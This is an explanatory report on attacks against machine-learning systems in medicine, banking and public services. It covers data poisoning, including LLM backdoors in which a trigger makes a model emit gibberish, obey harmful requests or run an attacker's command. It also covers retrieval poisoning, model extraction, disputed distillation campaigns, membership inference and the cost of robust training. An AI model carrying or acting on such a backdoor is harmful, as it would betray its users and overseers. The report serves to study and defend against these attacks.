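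## Corrupting training data and reference sources

In data poisoning, an attacker plants false material in something a system uses for many cases, such as the text a developer collects to train a language model, the labels a bank uses to retrain its fraud model, or a source a system searches when it answers a question. Poisoning can therefore affect many more cases than a hidden command in a petition or medical record, which can affect only those in which a model reads that file.

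| Where the false material goes | Who could plant it | Cost to the attacker | When the effect appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | anyone whose writing a developer may collect from the web | cheap to write, but inclusion is uncertain | when the developer releases a model trained on it, often months later |
| Labels for retraining | a fraudster whose payments pass unnoticed, or an insider | stolen accounts and the risk of arrest | after the next retraining, possibly the next day |
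| Sources for answers | anyone who can add to or edit the source | little for an open website, a break-in or an insider for a closed library | as soon as the software indexes the entry |

### Medical misinformation in training data

During pretraining, a language model learns from an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. During post-training, the developer then uses smaller, selected sets of examples to teach the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A false claim in the pretraining text makes the model slightly more likely to repeat it in its answers.

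In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* article, Alber and colleagues at New York University tested how little false training text it takes to corrupt a model. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with 2,000 false articles about vaccines. Clinicians then judged the model's answers. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful answers increased by 4.8% and calls the process low-cost and technically simple.

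The size of that effect depends on whether the 4.8% is a relative increase or an increase in percentage points. If a model had given 200 harmful answers in 1,000, the first would bring the number to about 210 and the second to 248. Either increase would be modest in one model but serious in a chatbot that millions of people consult.

The team simulated an attack on the Pile, a public training dataset. An altered copy of the dataset affects only models trained on that copy. NYU Langone, the team's own institution, says the researchers injected misinformation into models such as GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, but that can't be right because outsiders don't control those models' training data.

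The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, explain that the early benchmarks consist of closed, exam-style questions that mainly test recall. The questions also cover the whole of medicine, so errors on one topic barely change the score. If five of 1,000 questions concerned vaccines and a poisoned model got all five wrong, its score would fall by only half a percentage point. Goh and colleagues expect, but have not shown by testing, that newer tests that make a model reason through a whole case will expose more poisoned models. Such tests would not help detect a behaviour that appears only after a phrase the tester doesn't know.

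Alber and colleagues also built a filter that checks a model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links, such as the link between a drug and a disease it treats. According to the review, the filter caught 91.9% of the harmful content, and 81.3% of what it flagged was harmful. Roughly one warning in five was therefore a false alarm, and the share would be higher in a service where harmful answers are rarer than in the test. The review gives an F1 score, which combines the two percentages, of 85.7%, but the score calculated from them is 86.3%, so at least one of the three figures is slightly off.

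The filter is also only as reliable as the graph. Developers build such graphs from medical literature. *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, by Yang, Xu and colleagues, investigated whether text from a language model could corrupt these graphs. If a graph is out of date, the filter may flag a correct new finding as false.

### A backdoor from 250 documents

Earlier studies of pretraining usually assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the text. If an attacker plants *N* documents with an average length of *L* tokens in a collection of *D* tokens, then

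*poisoned share = N · L / D*

If an attack required false documents to make up a fixed share of the training data, the attacker would need twice as many whenever the developer doubled the collection. Very large models would then be quite safe, because their training data would dilute the false text.

A study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute contradicted this in October 2025. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They gave larger models more text, usually about 20 tokens per parameter, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

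The researchers measured gibberish by perplexity, which shows how unpredictable a text of *n* tokens is:

*perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ ln P(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens))*

Souly and colleagues counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised a model's perplexity by more than 50. A model choosing evenly among 50 tokens at every step would have a perplexity of 50. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough for any model. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. The attack worked about equally well even though these shares differed by a factor of more than 20.

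Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. For the Llama model, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. Fine-tuning data often come from outside contractors, so an attacker might be able to poison them too, though Souly and colleagues note that nobody has studied as closely how practical this is.

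The main experiment tested an easy and fairly harmless behaviour, producing gibberish, which a hospital would notice in a chatbot. It might not notice a chatbot that recommended the wrong dose. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviours, and that earlier work found complex behaviours harder to implant. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives realistic post-training. In a separate experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

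An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Anthropic considers this the main obstacle, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. It may not be very difficult, as Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27% of one common training dataset. The 0.27% share is 270 times the share in the vaccine experiment, although it is an estimate of what an attacker could do, not a measurement from an actual attack.

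In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues ran the missing test of whether a backdoor survives post-training, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They studied agents that run commands on a user's computer. They pretrained models with up to four billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then put them through several stages of clean post-training. The poisoned documents in the pretraining data stated in ordinary prose that a certain trigger called for a certain command, which in a real attack would download and run the attacker's software. The paper also cites research from this year which found that planted content can enter realistic web-crawl pipelines.

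With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the largest model issued the command for 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was a type of ordinary-looking file path, and for 10.5% when it was a rare string of characters. It almost never did so without a trigger, and the poisoning did not affect its scores on normal tasks. These rates are high partly because the researchers ran each prompt 32 times and counted the attack as successful if the model issued the command even once.

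Smaller amounts of poison had a much weaker effect. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the model issued the command for 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. If all prompts were equally vulnerable, about one attempt in 2,300 would succeed. The 0.1% poisoning rate corresponds to about 500,000 documents of the same length. A few hundred documents can make a model produce gibberish, but these results don't show that so few can implant a harmful action that works reliably and survives post-training. However, Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable, and commercial models are far larger than theirs.

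### False labels in fraud retraining

A fraud model learns from past payments that the bank has labelled as fraudulent or legitimate. A fraudster can't write these labels, but can exploit the fact that the bank doesn't know about every fraud. Investigators check so few payments that the bank usually learns of a missed fraud only if the customer reports it. According to *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022), a report may take days, and some customers rarely read their statements. Until the fraud is reported, the payment can enter the training data as legitimate.

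Take a deliberately simple model that looks only at the amount. It calculates the average legitimate payment *m_L* and the average fraudulent one *m_F*, and stops any payment at or above the midpoint:

*boundary = (m_L + m_F) / 2*

Suppose the training data contain 90 legitimate payments that average €1,000 and 90 frauds that average €5,000. The boundary is halfway between the two averages, at €3,000. A thief sends ten payments of €2,900, which all pass, and nobody reports them. The bank retrains the model with these ten labelled as legitimate. The legitimate average rises to €1,190 and the boundary to €3,095. The thief can now send ten payments of €3,090, and if these also go unnoticed, the next boundary is about €3,181.

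If the bank had recognised the first ten payments as frauds, the average fraudulent payment would have fallen to €4,790 and the boundary to €2,895. The model would then have stopped any further payments of €2,900. The same payments can strengthen or weaken the model, depending on whether the bank labels them as fraud.

A real bank has far more data. With 9,000 legitimate payments instead of 90, the first ten frauds would have moved the boundary by only about €1. But real models also use features based on each customer's past payments, so a thief can focus on changing what looks normal for a few victims. At a large bank, this might hardly change the overall detection rate.

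In *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023) simulated such an attack on two sets of real bank transactions with synthetic frauds added. They believe their work is the first on poisoning in fraud detection. Their simulated thief, like the one in Carminati's experiments, tested payments on a surrogate model before sending them. The bank's model was then trained on the frauds it had missed, so the thief could gradually steal more.

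A thief who knew everything about the system stole up to a million euros from 30 victims undetected. A thief with partial or no knowledge was caught in 55% to 91% of cases, but often only after weeks, and the average amount stolen ranged from €41,995 to €388,342. These sums include money the thief could have taken by evasion alone, so they overstate what the poisoning added. Paladini and colleagues reduced the losses considerably by training the models on artificial frauds in advance, but false positives rose by 13% to 83%, depending on the model.

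Banks can't easily avoid the problem by retraining less often. Waiting a few months would give more victims time to complain, which would correct more labels, but *FPR Estimation for Fraud Detection in the Presence of Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2023) points out that this discards the recent data that are most useful against new methods. The paper also describes false labels that no complaint will correct. Fraudsters looking for a profile that gets past the model abandon accounts that look suspicious but are never used for anything that would justify calling them fraudulent.

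An insider could change labels directly. Some data labellers allegedly did this by sabotaging their work, according to the account from the 2022 Grosse survey. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of research on financial AI, describes how attackers might reverse the default labels on selected past borrowers, which would train a credit model to approve risky loans or reject good customers. In *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (2025), poisoning reduced a model's accuracy from 97.2% to 74.5% and the share of insurance frauds it caught from 88% to 47%.

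Those figures may be unreliable. Together with the F1 scores, they imply that about 8% of the test claims were fraudulent before the attack and about 20% afterwards, although the test set should have been the same. One possible explanation is that false labels also got into the test data, which would exaggerate the damage.

### False entries in sources a model looks up

Many medical assistants don't rely only on what a model learned in training. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the user's question and adds the best matches to the model's input. It usually turns the question and the passages into vectors and compares them, much as a voice check compares voiceprints. A false entry has to pass two stages:

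*P(false answer) = P(entry is among the retrieved passages) × P(model relies on it, once retrieved)*

An attacker who knows the question in advance can write an entry that closely matches it. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that this makes the attack easier to calculate. It instead studies entries that work when the attacker doesn't know the question, in systems that retrieve both images and text. It also cites several earlier studies in which altered medical sources misled a system's reasoning and advice. A related attack called Medusa was, like the others, laboratory work. Researchers altered the image that the user submits, so that the system retrieved the wrong material from an unaltered collection.

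The danger for a deployed system depends mostly on who can write to the collection it searches. A hospital tool that searches only the hospital's own approved guidelines is exposed to staff, suppliers and intruders, while a chatbot that searches the open web is exposed to anyone with a website. If a false article on the web also contains a command, the attack is also an indirect prompt injection. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* considers such injection often more pressing than data poisoning for deployed tools that retrieve documents. That seems right, because the attacker doesn't have to wait for a new model or hope that a developer collects the text.

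A false entry in a reference source is easier to remove than false information a model learned in training, because the operator can delete the entry and later searches won't find it. But by then it may have affected the advice given to every patient whose doctor asked a related question, whereas a false statement in one patient's note would affect only that patient.

### Why a real case would be hard to recognise

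No one has established whether a deployed system at a bank, health service or public body has been poisoned. The studies described here are experiments and reviews, and none of their results comes from a confirmed incident.

Deliberate corruption of pretraining data is hard to prove, partly because its effects are delayed. By the time a chatbot gives harmful advice, the web page behind it may have disappeared, and outsiders usually can't inspect the developer's training data. Goh and colleagues warn that staff may mistake the fault for an attack on the running system. Even someone who found the page would have to show that its author meant to corrupt a model, since many people post medical falsehoods they believe.

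In fraud detection, a poisoned label looks the same as an ordinary missed fraud. A bank could correct the labels after customers complain, retrain the old model and check whether its boundary between fraudulent and legitimate transactions moves back. If it did, this would show that the frauds had affected the model, but not that the thief intended it, because a thief who only wanted the money would have left the same evidence. A tax authority that audits a small share of returns and retrains its model on the results would face the same uncertainty.

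Tampering with reference sources is easier to investigate than tampering with training data if the operator logs which passages the model received with each question. An investigator can then find the false entry, see who added it and list the answers it may have influenced.

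## Copying a model or extracting its data through queries

In an extraction attack, someone queries a model to build a working copy of it or to learn about the people in its training data. Unlike poisoning, extraction doesn't change the model, so its owner may not notice. Researchers worked out the basic method years ago, and AI companies now accuse competitors of using a version of it on a huge scale.

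### Solving for the weights

Logistic regression is the easiest model to copy. With *d* fields, the score is

*p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + w_d·x_d))*

The attacker doesn't know the *d* weights or the intercept *b*, which makes *d* + 1 unknowns. Rearranging the formula gives

*ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + … + w_d·x_d*

Each exact score therefore gives one linear equation. With *d* + 1 well-chosen queries, an attacker can find every unknown, so a model with two fields takes three queries.

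| Query (x₁, x₂) | Score *p* | ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) | Equation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.269 | −1 | b = −1 | b = −1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | b + w₁ = 0 | w₁ = 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.731 | 1 | b + w₂ = 1 | w₂ = 2 |

The attacker can now calculate any score without querying the model. At (1, 1), for example, the sum is 2 and the score is 0.881. The attacker has to choose queries carefully, because asking about (2, 0) instead of (0, 1) would have revealed nothing about *w₂*. A model trained on ten million loans is as easy to copy as one trained on a thousand if both use the same fields.

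In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues copied logistic regression models with two possible outcomes by querying them. Each copy took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and would have cost less than ten cents at the price Google then charged for predictions.

They also attacked models hosted by Amazon and BigML, which sold predictions online. The services were live, but the researchers had trained the target models themselves, so no customer lost anything. The last three attacks in the table ran on the researchers' own computer.

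| Training data | Type of model | Queries | Agreement with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income data (on Amazon) | logistic regression | 1,485 | 100% |
| German Credit (on BigML) | decision tree, 26 leaves | 1,150 | 100% |
| Medical Cover | decision tree, 49 leaves | 1,788 | 100% |
| IRS Tax Patterns | decision tree, 318 leaves | 29,609 | 100% |
| Census data, predicting race | small neural network | 11,125 | over 99.9% |

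Amazon's service sorted numbers into bins before scoring them, so the researchers first had to find the edges of the bins. Those edges revealed information about the training data. If a lender had trained the model on its past borrowers, for example, the edges could show the income levels that divide those borrowers into groups of equal size.

A decision tree gives the same score to every record that ends in the same leaf, so the attacker uses the score to recognise the leaf rather than to solve an equation. They change one field until the score changes, then keep halving the interval to find the cut-off. For an income between 0 and €100,000, 17 halvings locate the cut-off to within a euro. The attacker then repeats the search from the new leaf.

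BigML made this easier by answering queries that left fields blank, which let the researchers explore a tree from the top. Without blank fields, copying the tax tree took 101,057 queries instead of 29,609. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that random forests and other combinations of models would be harder to copy, but they didn't test any. Many fraud detectors are combinations of trees, so they may be harder to copy than the results for single trees suggest.

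### Rounded scores and yes-or-no answers

Operators can make copying harder by giving less precise answers. If the model in the first example rounded its scores to one decimal place, the attacker would see 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. They would calculate an intercept of −0.85 and weights of 0.85 and 1.69, and estimate the score at (1, 1) as 0.845 instead of 0.881. With a threshold of 0.5, this copy would still make the same decisions as the original, because the intercept and both weights happen to shrink by the same proportion. Rounding usually shifts the boundary a little, but the attacker can correct for this with more queries.

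In tests by Tramèr and colleagues, rounding scores to four or five decimal places did nothing to protect logistic regressions with several possible outcomes. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attack, but it still worked far better than an attack without scores. Several of the decision trees became much harder to copy at three or four places, because different leaves began to show the same score. Rounding should also hide more in fraud detection, where most scores are close to zero. Rounded to two places, scores of 0.001 and 0.004 both become 0.00, although the second payment is four times as risky.

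An operator can also withhold the score and answer only yes or no. In the two-field example, the attacker keeps *x₂* at 0 and raises *x₁* until the answer changes at 1. With *x₁* at 0, the answer changes when *x₂* reaches 0.5. The line through those two points, *x₁* + 2*x₂* = 1, gives the complete decision rule. The attacker can't recover the exact weights, since weights of 10 and 20 with an intercept of −10 would give the same decisions, but an applicant who only wants a yes doesn't need them.

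This search took about 2,050 queries on average, compared with 41 for the same models when exact scores were available. A second method trained a copy on the first answers, then queried the cases where the copy's predictions had the lowest confidence. It reached 99% agreement after an average of 827 queries. Withholding scores therefore increased the number of queries roughly 20 to 50 times but did not prevent the attack.

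Large neural networks have too many weights to recover exactly, so an attacker usually trains a copy that behaves similarly. In the 2016 tests, copying even small networks took an average of 108,200 queries when the networks returned only the predicted category. The copies' predictions matched the originals' on about 99% of realistic records.

Agreement rates can mislead in the same way as accuracy, because a "copy" that approves every payment would agree with most of a fraud model's decisions. The 2016 figures also come from small models on services that have since changed, so they don't show how many queries it would take to copy a bank's current model.

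### What a copy is good for

One motive for copying a model is to save money. Copying the German Credit tree took 1,150 queries, so anyone who wanted more predictions than that could copy it and stop paying for each one. A competitor can also avoid the cost of collecting data and developing its own model.

The other use of a copy is to prepare an evasion attack offline, as the simulated bank thieves did with their surrogate models. The copy doesn't have to be very good. Tramèr and colleagues cite work by Papernot and others in which a substitute that matched its target only about 80% of the time was enough to create altered inputs that often fooled the target. They also note that evasion is generally easier than extraction. A criminal who needs to get only one payment approved may therefore never need a copy.

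### The copied email filter

The best-documented example of this second use is from outside the three sectors and involves Proofpoint's email filter. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, states that an attacker could collect scores from the headers of filtered emails, build a "copy-cat" model and write messages that receive better scores.

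Researchers at the security company Silent Break Security carried out this attack. PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, which reproduces the ATLAS record, classes the case as an exercise and reports that malicious emails got past the live system. It was therefore a demonstration on a live system, although its entry in a vulnerability database can make it look like a crime.

Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains that if someone wrote to an address that didn't exist, the customer's own mail server might return the message with the score still in its header. Proofpoint rated the flaw low severity (3.7 out of 10). It argued that the filter did not use the copied score, an interim figure, directly to block spam, that the company updated its spam rules every five minutes, and that most customers also used a second engine that adapts to each recipient.

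These are the supplier's own arguments, but they are specific. If they are correct, a later stage could still have blocked a message with a good interim score, so the demonstration may not have worked equally well against every customer. Proofpoint recommended that customers reject mail to non-existent addresses before it reaches their servers, and told them they could also remove the score from the header. Both measures hide the model's output without changing the model. Proofpoint said removing the header would not make the filter less effective, since customers mostly used the header to see how the filter had scored their mail.

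### Alleged copying of language models

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on answers from a stronger "teacher". Companies routinely do this to make smaller versions of their own models. Doing it with someone else's model without permission is a "distillation attack", which Lawfare treats as another name for model extraction. The student learns some of the teacher's skills but doesn't obtain its weights, so it is a much looser copy than the ones Tramèr made.

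In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Google reported an attack of 100,000 queries on its Gemini model in the same month, according to Lawfare.

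On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory on "industrial-scale distillation campaigns". Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the advisory named six companies, including the three that Anthropic had accused. Anthropic said it had by then disrupted further campaigns by seven China-based laboratories, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*. At the end of the month, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distilling models, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

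Anthropic can read its own logs, so it is well placed to know that thousands of accounts sent similar queries. It is harder to show who controlled the accounts and whether the answers were used to train a particular model. Anthropic says that it matched request data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic did not publish the underlying records in its post, where it also uses the case to argue for chip export controls. The US advisory adds an official accusation, but it is unclear how much the agencies relied on the companies' data.

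China's commerce ministry called the US claims groundless and said distillation was common practice, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). Moonshot had previously denied developing its models this way, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that the use of American models' answers to train Chinese ones had spread from research into industry (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, The Straits Times). This is the best independent evidence that the practice is widespread, but it doesn't confirm what Anthropic reported about the fraudulent accounts. Reuters also noted that distillation is not illegal in itself and can't reproduce all of a leading model's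 abilities.

Anthropic looks at the pattern of queries more than their content. One request for expert data analysis is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from coordinated accounts stand out. IBTimes UK reports that, according to Anthropic, new safeguards cut the data harvested by around 90% to 99%, and the extraction of reasoning tokens, the text a model produces while working through a problem, fell by a factor of 10 to 100. A cut of 90% to 99% is the same as a fall by a factor of 10 to 100, so the two figures may not be separate evidence.

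The safeguards may also have shifted distillation to other companies' models. IBTimes UK cited unnamed sources who said that Chinese laboratories had turned to OpenAI's models after Anthropic tightened its defences. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, Reuters reported in November that Moonshot had begun distilling Google and Meta models as OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out.

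### Recovering data about people

An attacker may query a model to find out whose records it was trained on, rather than to copy it. This is called membership inference, and it can reveal a diagnosis to someone who already has the person's record. For example, if a hospital trained a model only on patients with HIV, anyone whose record was in the training data has HIV.

The attack exploits the fact that many models fit their training records better than new ones. If *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct answer for a record, the error is

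*L = −ln p*

The attacker guesses that the record was in the training data if *L* is below a chosen limit. *L* is 0.01 when the model gives the correct outcome a probability of 0.99, and 0.51 when it gives a probability of 0.6. Some patients who were not in the training data are also easy to predict and have a low *L*, so the attacker will wrongly identify some of them as members.

Researchers often measure success on a test set in which half the records are members, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Such a result can make the attack look much more threatening than it is. Suppose a hospital trained its model on 10,000 of a region's million residents, and the attack flags 70% of those members but also 30% of everyone else. It would be 70% accurate on the balanced test. Across the region, it would flag 7,000 members and 297,000 other people, so only about 2% of the people flagged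 would be members.

An attack with modest average accuracy can also pose a serious risk to a few patients. With a stricter limit, the attack might identify only 5% of members and wrongly flag one in 10,000 non-members. It would then flag 500 members and 99 other people, so about five in six of those flagged would be members. (All these rates are invented.) Patients with rare conditions are probably most at risk, because a model is more likely to memorise an unusual record. A hospital that tests its model should therefore measure how many members an attacker could identify with few false alarms, as well as the average accuracy.

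Other attacks reconstruct training data. One targeted a face recognition model trained on photographs of 40 people. It searched for the image that the model most confidently assigned to each person, and needed about 20,600 queries to produce one recognisable face. Tramèr and colleagues later copied the model with 41,216 queries and ran the same search on the copy. They recovered all 40 faces with about a twentieth of the queries that the original method would have needed.

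This result doesn't carry over directly to the face checks that banks use. The model had a separate output for each of the 40 people, unlike software that compares two pictures. But the experiment shows that copying a model can be a first step towards recovering personal data, because the owner can't limit or observe queries to a copy.

Protecting personal data and protecting the model are separate tasks. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a training method that ignores its data and sets every weight to zero. An attacker can learn nothing about anyone from the resulting model but can copy it easily.

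### Banks, hospitals and public bodies

It is unclear whether anyone has copied a deployed model at a bank, health service or public body, or used one to work out whose records it was trained on. Musser and colleagues wrote in 2023 that attacks on AI systems had mostly occurred in research settings, but that is too old to settle the question, and a successful copy might never have become public.

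Loan models are harder to query than the services in the 2016 study. An applicant usually sees only a yes or no, can't set the fields that come from a credit bureau, and has to submit a new application for each query. The Hong Kong group that police arrested in 2023 made 90 loan applications in about ten months. At that rate, the 1,150 queries for the German Credit tree would take more than ten years. The group also spread its applications over 20 banks and lenders, which presumably did not all use the same model.

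Some ways of accessing a model reveal more about it than others. An online calculator that quotes a personal interest rate may in effect return a rounded risk score, possibly without requiring a full application. A loan broker sees the outcomes of many genuine applications and could train a copy on them without sending any suspicious queries. Hospital staff can run many records through a diagnostic tool as part of their work. An agency that scores tax returns or benefit claims for fraud reveals less if it keeps the scores secret, though outsiders may learn something from who gets audited.

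Query limits help most when accounts are hard to get. If a calculator allowed 20 queries a day per account, sending 1,150 queries would take 58 days with one account but only a day with 58. The alleged campaigns against Claude averaged only about 700 exchanges per account, and Anthropic says one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Identity checks at a bank make new accounts harder to get, although the false-face cases show that criminals can still get them.

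An operator that keeps its query logs has a fair chance of spotting a crude attack. Records in which one field changes in regular steps while the others stay the same don't look like those of ordinary customers, especially if they come from related accounts. But the number of queries alone may not stand out, because copying a small scoring model takes perhaps a few thousand, which a busy service could receive in minutes. The logs also don't record what the attacker does with the copy.

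## Technical and procedural defences, and what they cost

Query limits and logs make a model harder to copy, but they don't stop someone who needs only one altered input to fool it. An operator can make the model itself harder to fool, and can also change what surrounds it, such as the checks on its input, the actions it may trigger and the people who review its answers. All of these measures have drawbacks, usually wrong decisions about honest people or extra work for staff.

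### Training a model on attacks

Adversarial training is the main way to make a model more robust. Ordinary training adjusts the weights *θ* to make the average loss on the training examples as small as possible. Adversarial training does the same for the worst altered version of each example:

*minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), with no entry of δ larger than ε*

Adversarial training alters training examples to fool the current model, usually with projected gradient descent, then adjusts the weights so that the model gets the altered examples right. It repeats both steps throughout training. If each attack takes ten gradient calculations, this takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

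A model trained to resist attacks is usually less accurate on unaltered images. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*. They altered medical training images so that a model mistook each one for a randomly chosen class, then labelled the image with that wrong class. The new training set would look mislabelled to a specialist, but a second model trained only on this set still scored 59% on unaltered tissue slides, where guessing would score 11%. The faint patterns that an attack manipulates therefore carry diagnostic information, and a model that learns to ignore them loses some of that information.

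The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class. The corrupted images had changes such as blur, noise and altered contrast.

| Images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, unaltered | 88.6% | 76.1% |
| Tissue slides, corrupted | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans, unaltered | 82.9% | 72.6% |
| Retinal scans, corrupted | 27.7% | 60.9% |
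| All five image sets, under attack | 0.04% or less | 57–74% |

Across the five sets, adversarial training lowered performance on unaltered images by 2 to 12 points. It might still suit a hospital whose images vary in quality, since it helped with corrupted images in four of the five sets. But Mouton and colleagues used tiny images of 32 by 32 pixels and only one type of network. They also didn't train the ordinary models on corrupted images, which might have narrowed the gap.

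Results for everyday photographs are similar. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a related design. The robust models were less accurate by an average of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the test. The most robust model on the most popular test classified 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.3% under attack, so the attack still made about one in five of its correct answers wrong.

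Adversarial training seems to have smaller drawbacks for tabular data. In FraudBench, it recovered the whole loss on Lending Club data. In Baviskar's small credit-scoring study, it raised the AUC by only 0.008 both with and without an attack, so the model was slightly better overall but the attack did as much damage as before. Adversarial training did make the model's estimated probabilities more accurate under attack, reducing the average gap between predicted and actual default rates from about 8 percentage points to 3.

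### When a robust model is worth its price

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, a 2025 conference paper by Raff, Benaroch and Farris, argues that most organisations have no immediate need for a robust model. In their view, attacks on an average company's models are rare, partly because attackers often have easier options. Someone who can secretly alter a hospital scan, for example, could more easily change the patient's record. They also estimate that robust training adds 100 to more than 1,000 times the usual computation, far more than ten-step attacks alone would explain.

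They judge evasion by outsiders to be the only realistic threat to an average company. They call poisoning unrealistic and white-box attacks impractical. They consider extraction solvable with differential privacy, which adds controlled randomness so that no single person's record changes the output much. Differential privacy sacrifices some accuracy, and they concede that it only slows model theft. They dismiss poisoning partly because they think an attacker would have to change a lot of data, but the experiments with 250 planted documents cast doubt on that.

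To compare costs, let *A* be the ordinary model's accuracy, *z* the accuracy lost by making it robust, and *p* the share of decisions that are attacks. An ordinary error costs *c_n* and a successful attack costs *c_a*. If every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, the average costs per decision are

*ordinary model: c_n(1 − p)(1 − A) + c_a·p*

*robust model: c_n(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + c_a·p(1 − A + z)*

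Setting these equal and cancelling gives

*c_a·p(A − z) = c_n(1 − p)z*

The left side is the saving on attacks, and the right side is the cost of the extra ordinary errors. Solving for *z* gives the largest accuracy loss worth accepting, before training costs:

*z = c_a·p·A / (c_n(1 − p) + c_a·p)*

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of decisions are attacks, the break-even loss of accuracy is 0.95 percentage points when an attack does as much harm as an ordinary error, 8.7 points when it does ten times as much, and 48 points when it does a hundred times as much. Raff and colleagues calculate only the first figure, although they note that the two harms may differ by orders of magnitude.

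Training costs matter less to an organisation that makes many decisions. At equal error costs, the robust model pays off only if its extra cost per decision is below *c_n(pA − z)*. If an error costs €10 and robust training lowers accuracy by half a point, the limit is 4.5 cents. A bank that scores 100 million payments could spend up to €4.5 million on robust training, but a clinic that reads 10,000 scans could spend only €450.

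### How far the conclusion holds

Raff and colleagues say they assume a robust model stops every attack, but in their equation, attacks succeed as often as the model makes ordinary mistakes. Real models do worse than either assumption. The most robust model on Bunzel's most popular test gave wrong answers about a quarter of the time under attack. If a quarter of attacks succeed, the break-even loss at ten times the cost falls from 8.7 to about 7.6 points.

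Assuming that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds also favours robust models. Raff and colleagues cite tests in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time. If a third of attacks succeed, even a robust model that stopped them all would justify a loss of only about 3.4 points at ten times the cost. More realistic assumptions therefore strengthen their advice to an average company.

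The advice also seems right for most medical imaging today. If one scan in 100,000 is an attack, and an attack does a hundred times as much harm as an ordinary error, a defence is worth using only if it lowers accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The models of Mouton and colleagues lost 2 to 12 points.

Fraud is different because a false alarm may only require a phone call, while a missed fraud may cost thousands of euros. In the European card data, 0.17% of payments were fraudulent. If all of these were attacks on the model and each one cost a hundred times as much as an ordinary error, the break-even loss would be about 14 points. The attack rate may also rise if criminals find that a bank's model is easy to fool.

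No bank could accept a 14-point loss of accuracy. It would mean 140,000 more wrong decisions per million payments, and a bank with the staff to inspect 1% of payments could check only 10,000. The formula counts all ordinary errors equally, but a bank has to weigh missed frauds against false alarms and stay within its staff's capacity. It would learn more by testing a robust version of its model on its own data and counting both kinds of error. Raff and colleagues themselves name banks and governments as exceptions for which robustness should be a primary concern.

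### Eight cases reconsidered

To support their argument, Raff and colleagues reassessed cases from MITRE's ATLAS and added some well-known research. They kept eight cases, leaving out those with no independent details and those in which people didn't use machine learning, such as when Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages.

| Case | What Raff and colleagues recommend |
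|---|---|
| False faces on China's tax platform | fingerprints, or registration in person with a cryptographic key |
| Evasion of Proofpoint's email filter | nothing in particular, because other parts of the filter still worked |
| Malware disguised with text from an antivirus product's list of trusted files | a robust model |
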